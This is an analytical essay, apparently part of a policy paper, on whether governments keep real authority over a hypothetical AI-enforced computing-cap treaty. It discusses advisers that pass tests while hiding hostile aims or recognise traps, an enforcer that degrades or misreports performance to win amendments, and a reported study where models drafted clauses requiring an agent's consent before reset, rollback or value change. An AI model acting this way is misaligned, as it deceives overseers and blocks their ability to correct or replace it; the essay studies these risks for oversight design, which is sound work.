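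This is a reasonable argument for signing a settlement, but a much weaker argument that people could later revise it. Almost any set of terms is better than a war, so the comparison with war can't help a government choose between two amendments. The argument also suggests that states would want to settle questions of military power permanently, so that no one could reopen the contest. They could leave other matters open if they valued flexibility, but they might have no right left to revise the central ones.

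Trust between a leader and an AI adviser may not be enough to protect everyone else. An adviser could be knowledgeable, be honest with its leader and fully share his goals. If the advisers in both states are loyal to the leaders personally, they could still help those leaders take power and wealth from their own citizens.

### Trust that nobody can check

Critics can object that trusting an adviser does not give people control if nobody can check whether the trust is deserved. Lupia and McCubbins's model largely supports this objection. People follow advice when they believe the adviser is knowledgeable and on their side, but they choose well only if they are right about this. A government with a good adviser and one with a bad but convincing adviser would both feel well advised, and both would approve most of what they received.

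Defenders can answer that officials don't have to check every amendment if they can check the adviser. The obvious evidence is its track record, but forty good amendments in five years, as in the earlier example, would be encouraging but statistically weak. At the usual 95% confidence level, forty successes in a row rule out only a failure rate above about 7%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 successes, or more than 37 years at eight amendments a year, and the supplier would probably replace the model many times by then. The record also includes only failures that somebody noticed, and an adviser with hostile aims might behave perfectly until an amendment affected those aims.

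Testing the adviser on known cases is much faster. Officials could lower 900 thresholds in a copy of the treaty, tell the adviser only that forecasts are late, and see whether it finds the cause. They would know the right answer because they made the fault, and they could run hundreds of these tests before the adviser handled a real complaint. They could also give it data from before an old amendment and compare its forecast with what happened, provided it had not already learned the outcome in training.

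Such tests mainly measure knowledge. An adviser whose aims differ from the government's has no reason to fail them, because passing doesn't interfere with those aims. To learn about its aims, officials would need to tempt it. For instance, they could give it a draft containing a loophole that would profit its supplier and see whether it reports the loophole. A capable system might report the loophole only because it recognised the trap, so passing would be weaker evidence about its aims than failing.

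Defenders can also point out that governments can reverse a bad amendment. They could have each amendment expire after a trial period unless both states renew it. If a bad amendment does its harm evenly over a year, and the harm becomes obvious within a month, a one-month trial cuts it to a twelfth. With congruence at 0.5, the government could then try amendments whose full-year harm was up to twelve times the possible benefit, instead of only equal to it. Automatic expiry would also prevent a state that profits from a mistake from keeping it in force by vetoing the repair. However, either state could threaten to let a good amendment expire to win a concession.

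A trial period works only if people can see the harm and undo it. Late storm warnings are easy to notice, and a month of them may be tolerable. But a loophole could let a state finish a secret training run during the trial, and letting the amendment expire would not undo that. Governments could therefore reasonably rely on a well-tested adviser for guidance on amendments whose effects are visible and reversible, and demand proof they can check themselves for all others. Even the weather allowance would need such proof of its limit on hidden computing, and a new formula for detecting AI training would need far more.

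## The view that AI advice moves authority to the adviser

An adviser that passes every test can still end up making most of the decisions. It may choose which drafts reach a vote, know things that officials don't, and write the rules for changing the agreement. Economists studied the power that comes from making proposals and from private knowledge before AI advisers existed, mostly with school boards, legislatures and human experts in mind. Their arguments don't depend on voters being careless or easy to persuade, so they apply even to a government that takes its vote seriously. But they are based on models, and applying them to AI-enforced treaties is an inference.

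### One proposal, take it or leave it

Suppose the computing-cap treaty lets the enforcer monitor 20% of computing sites around the clock, and one of the governments wants 50%. Only the adviser drafts amendments, and it favours 100% because it was built to catch as much cheating as possible. If the government dislikes too much monitoring as much as too little, 80% is as bad for it as 20%, so it will accept any increase up to 80%. The adviser proposes 80%, and the amendment passes.

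*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) develops this model for local officials, such as school superintendents, who put a budget to the voters. If the voters reject it, spending falls back to a level usually set by law. If proposals competed, voters would get the level the middle voter likes best, but without competition they can't hold out for that level because nobody will offer it. The worse the fallback, the more the proposer gains. If the treaty allowed no monitoring, the government would accept 100%, which is as close to 50% as zero is.

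The government in this example fully understands the proposal and votes in its own interest, so a clearer explanation wouldn't help it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the agent has power because the principal doesn't know the options. The vote still has some effect, since a government that wanted 40% would end up with 60% instead of 80%.

The treaty's second government also limits what the adviser can get, because both must approve. The table assumes that the second government wants 40%.

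| Present level of monitoring | Most that a government wanting 50% accepts | Most that passes if a government wanting 40% must also agree |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 40% (no change) |
| 20% | 80% | 60% |
| 0% | 100% | 80% |

The second veto helps while the adviser is trying to raise the level, but it doesn't help anyone lower it again. Once an amendment passes, 60% becomes the status quo, even though both governments would prefer less. In the model, the proposer never offers less than the existing level, so the governments stay at 60% until one of them can propose its own amendment.

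Some early research suggests that the effect is real. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reported that controlling the agenda can be enough to determine a group's decision in some circumstances, though the limits of those circumstances were still unknown. Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test in Oregon, where the fallback for school budgets depended on a district's finances in 1916. Their model predicted that districts with a low fallback would spend more. They were still preparing the test when they published. A year later, in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), they extended the theory to proposers who can exploit a sequence of votes.

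AI could also weaken a proposer's monopoly. Romer and Rosenthal trace the monopoly to "barriers to entry" in drafting alternatives, and a ministry could get a rival draft from another AI system in minutes. But to write a useful draft, the system would need to know how it would affect 40,000 thresholds. If only one adviser has access to the enforcer's method and data, other systems can write drafts but can't forecast their effects. The treaty could give every government's chosen adviser a working copy of the enforcer, although that would also make it easier to search for loopholes.

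Automatic expiry protects a government against a bad amendment, but it can also strengthen the proposer. Romer and Rosenthal discuss plans in the US Congress to make agencies justify the whole budget of each federal programme every five years, and warn that an agency might gain from this if Congress was unwilling to let its programme lapse. In the treaty, letting a single amendment expire is fairly safe if the old terms were tolerable. But if the whole cap lapses unless the governments renew it, they may accept almost any renewal that the adviser drafts.

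### When the adviser is also the enforcer

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer can't change the fallback. That assumption fails in the computing-cap treaty if one system both advises and enforces, because the enforcer's weekly updates determine the fallback. In the example with one government, the highest acceptable level of monitoring is 100% minus the present level. If the enforcer let effective monitoring slip from 20% to 10%, the adviser could get 90% accepted instead of 80%.

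The system could do this without having a plan. If its developers reward it when governments approve its amendments, it might learn that amendments pass more easily after a bad month, and that certain updates to the thresholds tend to precede bad months. No one has shown an AI system doing this in a treaty or anything close to one, but having the same system update the thresholds and propose amendments creates the incentive.

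The combined system also supplies the evidence on how well the present terms work, so it could gain just as much by making them look worse than they are. If officials believed the enforcer was effectively monitoring 5% of sites when the true figure was 20%, they would accept up to 95%. After the vote, the same system applies the amendment and reports on whether it worked. Control over the fallback is a broader advantage than the conflict of interest Kolt describes, because it also affects amendments unrelated to AI.

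Combining the jobs still has practical advantages. The enforcer has the data and the method, and a separate adviser could misread both. Running two systems also costs more. A compromise would be to separate the jobs but give the adviser full access to the enforcer's records, and to have a third party measure results that matter to people, such as late storm warnings.

The treaty could also specify that, while an amendment is pending and for a set time after a rejection, the thresholds return to the last version both governments accepted. Romer and Rosenthal recommend a similar fallback for public spending, where a fallback above zero would control an agency's budget better than a threat to abolish the agency. But frozen thresholds go out of date, which the governments may accept for weather sites but not for the largest training centres.

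### Advice from a system with a different aim

Governments could do the drafting themselves and use the adviser only for facts, but a difference in aims would still make its reports less useful. Suppose officials want to grant the weather service exactly the computing it needs, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and consider every figure equally likely. The adviser knows the true figure but gives more weight to storm safety than the officials do, so it would prefer a grant 5 points higher. The officials know about this bias but can't check the figure. Economists call this cheap talk, because the adviser faces no penalty for sending one message instead of another and offers no proof.

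If officials believed an exact figure, the adviser would add 5 points. If they subtracted 5 from its reports, it would add 10. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the adviser in effect reports only a range that contains the true figure. Here it can use three ranges: 0 to 13.3, 13.3 to 46.7, and 46.7 to 100. The officials then choose the middle of the range, which is 6.7, 30 or 73.3.

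These boundaries remove any reason to exaggerate. When the true figure is 13.3, the adviser wants 18.3, which is equally far from 6.7 and 30, so it gains nothing by naming the higher range. Because the adviser is biased upwards, a claim that the weather service needs a lot is less credible, and the ranges grow wider towards the top.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the general condition for the boundaries. Put the scale from 0 to 1 and call the bias b. With losses that grow as the square of the error, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length x, their lengths add up to

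Nx + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since x must be positive, the number of ranges N must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1. When b is 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can send at most three distinct messages. When b is 1/4, it is exactly 1 for two ranges, so only one range is possible and the adviser can convey nothing, even though it knows the answer.

The government can avoid this loss of information by letting the adviser set the figure. The result is then always off by exactly the bias. The table compares the two arrangements in points on the 100-point scale, with the typical error measured as the root mean square.

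| Adviser's bias | Distinct messages | Typical error if officials decide after advice | Typical error if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 | 10 |
| 25 | 1 (no information) | 28.9 | 25 |
| 30 | 1 (no information) | 28.9 | 30 |

A government that cared only about accuracy would therefore hand this decision to the adviser unless the bias was larger than about 29 points. But the government would have to commit to not correcting the figure afterwards, because an adviser that expected a correction would exaggerate again and its advice would go back to being vague. In this model, the power to overrule the adviser, which a revision right is meant to preserve, makes the advice less informative. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, especially that officials can't check anything and consider every figure equally likely.

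This assumes that officials know how large the bias is, in which case their decisions are imprecise but their errors average out. If they underestimate the bias, their decisions move in the adviser's direction. Suppose they think it is 5 points when it is really 25, and interpret the three ranges as before. The adviser never reports the lowest range, and it reports the highest whenever the true figure is above 26.7. On average, the officials grant about 62 points when the weather service needs 50, and their typical error is about 22 points instead of the 12.6 they expect. They still do better than if they ignored the adviser, so they have no obvious reason to stop listening. They could discover the error by comparing past advice with the computing the weather service turned out to need, but many treaty decisions never produce such a clear answer.

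Uncertainty about an adviser's aims also hurts an honest adviser. Suppose an amendment is as likely to be good as bad, and officials think the adviser is equally likely to be truthful or to recommend approval every time. A recommendation to approve raises their estimate of the chance that the amendment is good from one half to only two thirds, even if the adviser is truthful. A recommendation to reject proves to them that the amendment is bad, because only a truthful adviser would make it.

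Real advice often need not be as unreliable as it is in the model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with theories in which evidence is verifiable, so that an adviser can withhold facts but can't lie about them. In the treaty, only claims that officials can't test on a copy of the enforcer, such as forecasts of cheating, would be close to cheap talk.

Comparisons can also be more credible than absolute claims. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants to sell either one. The buyer can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an adviser that favours any amendment over none might rank two drafts honestly, although officials shouldn't believe its claim that both are excellent. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because a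 slight preference for selling one good over the other could determine what the seller recommends.

### A second adviser

The standard remedy for biased advice is to hire another adviser. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, examined when this works. In their model, a decision maker consults two experts in turn, both of whom know more than she does. Consulting both always helps her if their biases are opposed, but never if their biases point the same way. Even with opposed biases, a single round of advice can't bring out the whole truth, but a longer debate that allows rebuttal can.

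The two governments in the computing-cap treaty would probably get some of this benefit. Each state's adviser has reason to expose an amendment that favours the other state, so officials could learn a lot by having the advisers answer each other. On other questions, the advisers could share a bias. Both suppliers might profit if the treaty required more AI monitoring, and both models might favour rules that are easy for AI systems to apply. A government could easily mistake the advisers' agreement for confirmation in these cases, as it could when two models share a blind spot.

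Wolitzky presents a stricter arrangement in which two advisers report at the same time. If their reports differ, the decision maker chooses an outcome that both advisers dislike. Each adviser then has reason to tell the truth if it expects the other to. Wolitzky says the required outcome may not be realistic, and the decision maker must also be willing to choose it. In the treaty, rejecting the amendment would punish both advisers only if both wanted it to pass. Two copies of the same model might also give the same false report, and matching reports would never trigger the punishment.

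An AI adviser may be able to predict what a rival AI system will recommend by putting the question to the same public model. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, studied an adviser that does this. Suppose an official has no firm view of her own and averages the recommendations of the adviser and the public model. The public model recommends 50, and the adviser's goal is for her to choose 70. If she always consults both, the adviser recommends 90 and she chooses 70, as she would have if she had consulted only the adviser.

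The adviser does worse when it can't predict whether the official will consult the public model. If she consults it half the time, the adviser's best recommendation in this example is 74, and she ends up at 62 or 74. A government could use this by making its checks irregular and keeping the second system private. But the adviser's target in Liu and Sinchaisri's model may be the truth, in which case an occasional second opinion from a worse system pulls the official away from the right answer. Liu and Sinchaisri also assume that people treat both recommendations as honest estimates. An official who knew that the adviser was compensating for the public model would trust the adviser less.

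### Who writes the amendment clause

An AI system that drafts a new agreement would probably also draft its amendment clause, which determines who may propose changes, how many parties must agree and what happens while a change is pending. The clause may also determine whether the parties can replace the AI system as their adviser, and the system could have a direct interest in that.

*Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) examines what AI systems write when asked to make such rules. Models from six families wrote constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents in 40 sessions run in April 2026. In each session, a single model played six or seven characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a neutral secretary. Half the sessions added an authoritarian character. The debaters wrote separate proposals, reacted to the pooled list and made final arguments.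 The secretary then drafted a constitution, and the debaters voted on it clause by clause. The sessions produced 627 clauses.

Rules on consent to modification appeared in 35 of the 40 sessions and in every model family. Some required an agent's consent before anyone could return it to an earlier version, merge it with another agent, rewrite its values or end its existence. Thirteen clauses in eleven sessions dealt with returning to an earlier version, and several made this a right of the agent. One prohibited resets without consent, "except as a necessary, proportionate, and audited last resort". Of the constitutions' 49 clauses on agents changing themselves, 41 granted a right to do so and none banned it.

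A consent rule of this kind would defeat a basic remedy in the computing-cap treaty. If an update in March makes the enforcer slow down storm forecasts, the obvious repair is to restore the February version, but the governments would need the approval of the system they were trying to repair. A clause requiring the enforcer to certify that an amendment is technically workable before it takes effect could do much the same thing. Officials might well sign that clause without recognizing it as a third veto.

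The experiment gives little reason to think that a model would slip such a clause into a treaty. The instructions told the models that they were writing for an AI nation in a virtual world and asked for an "AI Bill of Rights", with protections and red lines. Models trained on human law would probably respond with rules about consent, which are common in medicine and data protection. One model family reproduced the European Union's legal definition of consent almost word for word. People appeared in the constitutions of only 13 sessions, which Ricaud and Galushko attribute to instructions that cast humans as visitors and never mentioned their rights. The models were also smaller or older than the leading systems of 2026.

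The text shows that current models can readily write this kind of clause and leave out its consequences. None of the clauses addresses whether an agent's consent still counts after a reset turns it into a different version. A government that asked for a clause protecting the "integrity" of its enforcer could get a polished draft with the same gap. To learn whether models favour themselves, researchers would have to ask for an amendment clause between governments without mentioning AI rights. They would then have to compare drafts by models told they will serve as the adviser with drafts by models not told this.

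The sessions also had an unplanned agenda effect. The software loaded the characters in alphabetical order by file name, so the digital rights expert always proposed first and headed the secretary's list. That character supplied 36% of the clauses whose source Ricaud and Galushko could trace, against about 15% for each of the other regular debaters, and they attribute the difference to the order. The secretary also misreported some votes. Even with no difference in aims, a system that collects proposals and writes the draft can strongly influence the result.

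### Authority without a misaligned adviser

An adviser does harm when its aims differ from the government's and it uses its position to change the outcome. In the monitoring example, the harm is the gap between the 50% the government wanted and the 80% it got. The adviser's motive doesn't change that gap. Romer and Rosenthal allow that a school superintendent who asks for too much money may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the community, and an adviser that wants 100% monitoring could have an equally respectable reason.

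Authority can also pass to the adviser without any harm of this kind, as it did with the forty good amendments that no official could explain. If the adviser favours 50% and is the only source of workable drafts, the governments get 50% only because the adviser offers it, and they could not have got it from an adviser that favoured 80%.

Defenders of AI advice can reply that an unbiased adviser is just an instrument. A minister who reads a thermometer hasn't handed authority to it, and an unbiased adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model supplies the true figure. This is a good answer if the minister knew what she wanted before she asked, as she does in the models, where each side's aims are fixed at the start. A real minister probably has no view on whether 50% or 60% of sites need monitoring until someone describes how rivals might cheat. If the adviser provides that description, it helps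 to form her aim as well as the proposal, and her vote is a weak check on either.

Rival advisers and tests for bias can reduce harm, but they do much less to keep ministers in charge, because two honest advisers who agree leave ministers with as little to decide as one. To keep authority, the governments would need the power to propose their own amendments, and would need to use it often enough that their staff can still write them. But officials' drafts may be worse, and a vote on many competing drafts may produce no stable winner. Romer and Rosenthal note that a single proposer at least ensures a decision. A simpler precaution is for ministers to write down what they want, and why, before they see any draft, so they can tell later how far the adviser has moved them.

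## The view that terms must stay simple enough for people to judge

Ministers who write down what they want before they see a draft still have to compare the two, and they can't do that if they can't follow the draft. A more radical remedy starts from the terms themselves. If people need to understand terms in order to revise them, governments should accept only terms that their own officials can review. On this view, the computing-cap treaty went wrong when the two governments accepted 40,000 thresholds, and better advice afterwards can't fix that.

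Applied strictly, this view would leave governments with very short treaties. A more practical version allows detailed terms but keeps them within limits that people can judge. The evidence comes mainly from bank regulation and chemical weapons treaties, where people wrote and applied the rules. It can show how simple rules perform in those settings, but not how they would perform with an AI enforcer.

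### Simple rules for complicated banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, supporters of simple banking rules argued that such rules are easier to monitor and harder to game, while their opponents thought a complicated world needs complicated rules. Kwak (2012) called the debate mostly "a shouting match over broad principles". Haldane and Madouros (2012), both then at the Bank of England, supported the case for simplicity with numbers in *The dog and the frisbee*. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant.

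They began with the growth of the rulebook.

| Rules | Year | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Glass-Steagall Act (US) | 1933 | 37 pages |
| Basel I (international) | 1988 | 30 pages |
| Basel II | 2004 | 347 pages |
| Basel III | 2010 | 616 pages |
| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | 2010 | 848 pages, plus 8,843 pages of detailed rules by July 2012 |

By 2012, American agencies had finished only a third of the Dodd-Frank rules. Basel I had five risk weights, and a bank could work out its required capital with pen and paper. Basel II encouraged banks to use their own risk models, and by 2012 a large bank needed several million calculations. Regulators had agreed to a method but could hardly tell whether its results were prudent. The governments in the computing-cap treaty have also agreed to a method whose results they can hardly judge.

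Haldane and Madouros then tested whether the extra detail had helped. They studied about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the crisis. The complex measure of a bank's strength compares its capital with its assets after weighting each asset for risk. Before the crisis, this measure did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between those 37 banks and the rest. The simple measure, the leverage ratio, leaves out the weights. It had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average in the 37 banks, a statistically significant difference.

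They explain that a complex model fitted to a short history fits chance variation as if it were a pattern. In one simulation, they generated market data from a known formula. With less than about two years of data, a simple model made better predictions than that formula did.

Simple rules don't always work better than detailed ones. Among some 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the risk-weighted measure predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. This may be because these banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which could have pushed them towards riskier assets, or because their business was simple enough for a detailed rule to work.

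These results concern how well rules perform, but even a simple rule can be hard to judge. Anyone can read Basel III's minimum leverage ratio of 3%, but Haldane and Madouros estimate that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis, and nobody could have learned that from the text. Limits on AI training have the same problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, but they concede that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. Still, a single number gives people something definite to argue about. A minister can ask three institutes whether it should be higher, but she can't usefully ask that about several million risk estimates.

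Simple rules may also require simpler things to regulate. Rehm reports in *U.K.'s Haldane* that Haldane offered banks simpler rules in exchange for structural reform. If weather services had their own inspected sites, the governments in the computing-cap treaty could drop much of the formula that distinguishes forecasting from AI training. But they would have to pay for duplicate hardware, and inspectors would have to check that nobody used it for training.

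### A treaty of 350 words and one of 200 pages

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war, has about 350 words, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has more than 200 pages. Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that the shorter treaty coped better with new weapons.

In 1965 the press reported that American and South Vietnamese forces had used potent new tear gases in combat. The Geneva Protocol doesn't mention tear gas, but it bans poisonous "or other gases" and anything analogous, and most governments thought this wording was broad enough to cover it. When the United States wanted to join the Protocol, only Australia and Portugal openly supported its narrower reading. It eventually renounced the use of tear gas in war, and nobody had to amend the treaty.

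The Chemical Weapons Convention includes long lists of specific chemicals, but they did not cover novichoks, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had secretly developed. After an attacker used one in 2018 against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, the members negotiated an addition to the lists. According to Costanzi Research, they approved it on 27 November 2019 and it took effect on 7 June 2020, about 27 months after the attack. Canfil reports that the poison used on the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, two months after the addition took effect, was a related agent that the new entries did not cover.

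Canfil's explanation depends on the difference between general and vague terms. A general term covers a broad category, so people readily agree that a car is a "vehicle" even if the rule is older than cars. A vague term, such as "too high", has unclear boundaries, so each side can read it in its own favour.

He tested this on 450 law students and lawyers, who wrote advice about an imaginary treaty limiting satellites. One version of the treaty defined the restricted satellites narrowly, by the planet at the centre of their orbit, and another used broader wording. With the narrow text, participants restricted a new satellite of a familiar type but tended to permit one with an unprecedented orbit. With the broader text, they tended to restrict both. Telling some participants that their client badly wanted permission made no significant difference to their conclusions, although persuasive advice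 could win prize money. The broader version also contained some vague provisions, so generality seems to have had a stronger effect than vagueness in this scenario.

The historical comparison is weaker than the experiment. Canfil writes that other states could not accuse Russia of a breach because novichok was missing from the lists. But under the Convention's text, the lists identify chemicals for inspection and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty, repeats this wording in *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, a definition also published by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament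 research institute, describes "outright accusations of non-compliance" among the members and asks whether the amendment solved the deeper problems or only hid them temporarily.

Both treaties therefore contain a general ban. The Convention adds lists that determine what members must declare and what inspectors check, while the Protocol has no inspections. An AI enforcer has to measure and classify computing, so a computing cap needs the kind of detail the Convention has. The argument over tear gas under the shorter Protocol lasted about ten years, much longer than the Convention's novichok amendment took.

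A broad reading also isn't correct just because people agree on it. Most lawyers might agree that a general ban on "large-scale AI training" covers a weather service that trains a forecasting model, and the governments would then need an amendment to permit the model.

### Designs that reduce what people must judge

Governments could combine several designs in one treaty. The table lists what each would require of officials.

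| Design | What people have to judge | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A short rule above detailed terms | whether results break the rule | which detailed term is at fault |
| Separate procedures for purposes and details | changes of purpose | changes of detail that alter the purpose in practice |
| Expiry unless renewed | whether the agreement is still worth having | which parts have got worse |
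| A limit on how fast terms may change | fewer changes at a time | slow drift in one direction |
| A right to pause, go back or leave | whether something is badly wrong | how to repair it |
| Limits that software checks | a few formal clauses | whether the clauses express what the parties meant |

In the computing-cap treaty, a short rule might be that the cap must not delay public weather forecasts. Officials could test it by looking at when the forecasts arrive. Banking regulators have used a numerical version. When Basel II let banks use their own models, a temporary floor kept each bank's total capital requirement from falling below 80% of the Basel I level. In the treaty, a floor of 95% of the original threshold for every weather site would have kept the 900 small cuts from lowering any site's threshold by more than 5% in total. Haldane and Madouros point out that a floor leaves the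 complicated rules in place, and they would prefer to remove the banks' models from regulation altogether.

Separate procedures let experts adjust the details while governments keep the decisions that matter most to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction, have published a draft treaty. Under Article XIV, the technical secretariat can change definitions and methods if a majority of the executive council agrees. Changing the purposes of the articles or the voting procedures requires an amendment, which at least a third of the member states must support considering and all must accept.

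Changing a definition can alter an agreement's purpose without changing its wording. If the secretariat decided that adapting an existing model no longer counted as training, the purpose of limiting training would read the same, but developers could do much more. *Article XIV* doesn't specify who decides whether a change is only a change of definition. A government worried about this could demand a rule that lets a fixed number of members have any change of definition treated as an amendment.

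Under the draft, a proposal recommended by the executive council also passes unless any member rejects it within 90 days, so a government that hasn't understood the proposal by the deadline accepts it by doing nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own procedure for changing its lists. The decision on novichok, published by the Government of Canada, records that all members received an evaluation of the proposal from the organisation's director-general. Even so, OPCW (2020) noted that the treaty had no explicit rules on what members must declare after an addition to the lists.

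Scher and colleagues would further concentrate the power to change terms. The United States and China would be the first members of the council, and a technical body could redefine which research is off limits. Scher and colleagues argue that limiting the number of parties needed for a change keeps the agreement flexible. Officials in only a few capitals would then have to understand a change, and the other members would depend on them.

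### Expiry and slower change

If an agreement expires unless the parties renew it, governments have to decide regularly whether they still want it. That is an easier question than how to amend it, but they can vote by the deadline without reading the terms. If all 40,000 thresholds came up for renewal each year, ministers would probably renew them as a block, especially if they could not accept losing the whole cap.

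The governments could instead let a tenth of the thresholds expire every five weeks or so. At a minute per threshold, two officials could check those 4,000 in about a week, and refusing to renew them would affect only part of the cap. The draft treaties don't settle how thoroughly governments would review such renewals, which is an empirical question. *Article XIV* has no automatic expiry but requires a review conference every three years. The enforcer in the computing-cap treaty would make about 156 updates in that time.

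Limiting how many thresholds the enforcer can change each week would help officials during those three years. If the limit were 400, one official could check all of a week's changes in a day, and the 900 cuts would have taken at least three weeks. The treaty could also limit the size of each change. If no threshold could move by more than 2% a week, the 13 weekly updates during a 90-day amendment could lower it by at most 23%, so the governments would know the largest possible cut while they deliberated.

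The same limit delays good corrections. Halving a dangerously loose threshold would take 35 weeks at 2% a week, which is more than enough time for a forbidden training run. The treaty could allow faster cuts than increases, but in the storm forecast case, a series of cuts caused the delay. By contrast, Scher and colleagues give a government five days to explain a suspected violation, half the limit in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and think even this may be too slow for AI. A fixed limit on how fast terms can change suits terms whose errors cause modest harm in either direction, which isn't true of the thresholds for the largest training sites.

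### Stopping without knowing the remedy

A government has to know what would work better before it can amend a treaty well. It can go back to an earlier version if it remembers one that was acceptable, and it can pause the treaty if it has good reason, such as late storm warnings, to think that something is wrong. The rights to revert and to pause are therefore the most likely to stay meaningful when people can no longer follow the terms, provided that governments can bear the consequences of using them.

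Whether a pause is worthwhile depends mostly on how much it stops. Suppose the late forecasts do a country 10 units of harm a week, and suspending the whole cap would do 50 because its rival could train freely. The government would not suspend the cap even if it were certain that the enforcer had caused the delay. Now suppose it could return only the weather sites to their spring thresholds, which would do 2 units of harm a week by creating extra opportunities for cheating. It should do so as soon as it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the enforcer is responsible. The figures are invented, but they show how a narrow pause could be worth using long before anyone has diagnosed the problem.

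Either state could abuse a pause to get computing it shouldn't have. The treaty could limit the number and length of each side's pauses, as Scher and colleagues allow at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country. Pauses also shouldn't need the enforcer's approval.

### Limits that a machine can check

Software can guarantee that a system stays within agreed limits, even if nobody reviews its individual actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes such a scheme for AI agents that work for people or companies. The parties write their limits as formal clauses, and the agent must supply a mathematical proof that an action keeps to them before it can act. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. The agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, but checking it is comparatively easy.

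In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. If it tries to book a hotel rated below 7 that pays the agency a commission, it can't prove that the booking obeys the clauses, so the booking doesn't go through. The family doesn't have to inspect or trust the agent.

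Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment of a contract, whatever the agent tries. They assume that the checker accepts only valid proofs, that the descriptions of the agent's tools cover everything the tools can do, and that the surrounding software works as specified. But this result concerns the contract's records, and a payment service might charge a fee that never appears in them. To protect the family's actual money, the contract needs two more conditions. The records must keep describing the world correctly, and correct records that satisfy the clauses must imply safety:

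ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⟹ Safe(w).

Here w is the state of the world, s is the state of the records, ρ(w, s) means that the records describe the world correctly, and C(s) means that they satisfy the clauses. For many contracts, someone can prove this implication too. The proof relies on the parties' definition of "Safe", so it can't show that they chose the right one. As Ciliberto and colleagues write, "An enforceable agreement need not be the agreement its parties intended." For example, a contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent could satisfy every clause by booking a useless trip.

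In the computing-cap treaty, the governments could agree that the thresholds may not add up to more than the cap, that no weather site's threshold may fall below 95% of its original level, and that no threshold may move by more than 2% a week. The enforcer could then rearrange 40,000 thresholds within those limits, and officials would have only three clauses to review. Checking compliance with clauses this simple takes only arithmetic. Proofs are more useful when the effects of an action depend on facts the system can't observe.

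Three clauses can still interact in ways that surprise the people who wrote them. Suppose the thresholds already add up to the full cap and the governments vote to cut the cap by 10% at once. No update can meet the new cap without breaking the 2% limit, so the enforcer can't make any update. To revise the cap safely, officials would have to notice this before the vote.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI "formalizers" could draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but that nobody wants. They have not tested this, and officials would again be relying on an adviser. However, officials can check an example of a bad outcome themselves, much as anyone can see that a flight in May doesn't fit a hotel booking in June. They learn much less if the formalizer reports finding none.

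Automatic enforcement also makes it harder to stop a mistaken clause from taking effect. Once the travel agent proves that it has met the contract's goal, the agency receives its €300 fee, and the family can't veto the payment. This protects the agency from a client who refuses to pay for finished work, but a family that left something out of the goal would still have to pay. If the agent hasn't met the goal within 30 days, the contract ends and the family gets the fee back. States would probably want a right to halt the enforcer regardless of any deadline or proof.

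### Loopholes, rivals and the price of leaving

Simple terms leave more for someone else to decide. Haldane and Madouros accept that simple rules rely heavily on judgement, and they want fewer but more experienced bank supervisors to exercise it. In an AI-enforced treaty, the enforcer would decide what counts as a "public weather forecast". Shortening the text could therefore replace thresholds that officials can at least look up with interpretations that nobody has written down. Canfil's results suggest choosing general words over vague ones, but his participants were human lawyers, and those who advised a government were concerned about its reputation with other states. The parties could also require the enforcer to publish each new interpretation and wait for their approval before applying it. But the detail would then return, as it did when American regulators produced a 298-page consultation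 document on banning banks from trading on their own account.

Parties that accept complexity may also gain from it. Basel II let banks that used complex models hold less capital. A detailed treaty could also let a state use more computing without more risk. If a simple rule needs a 20% safety margin below the cap and a detailed one needs only 5%, the detailed rule allows about 19% more computing. Two governments bound by the same simple rule lose equally, so neither falls behind the other, but both may fall behind a state outside the treaty.

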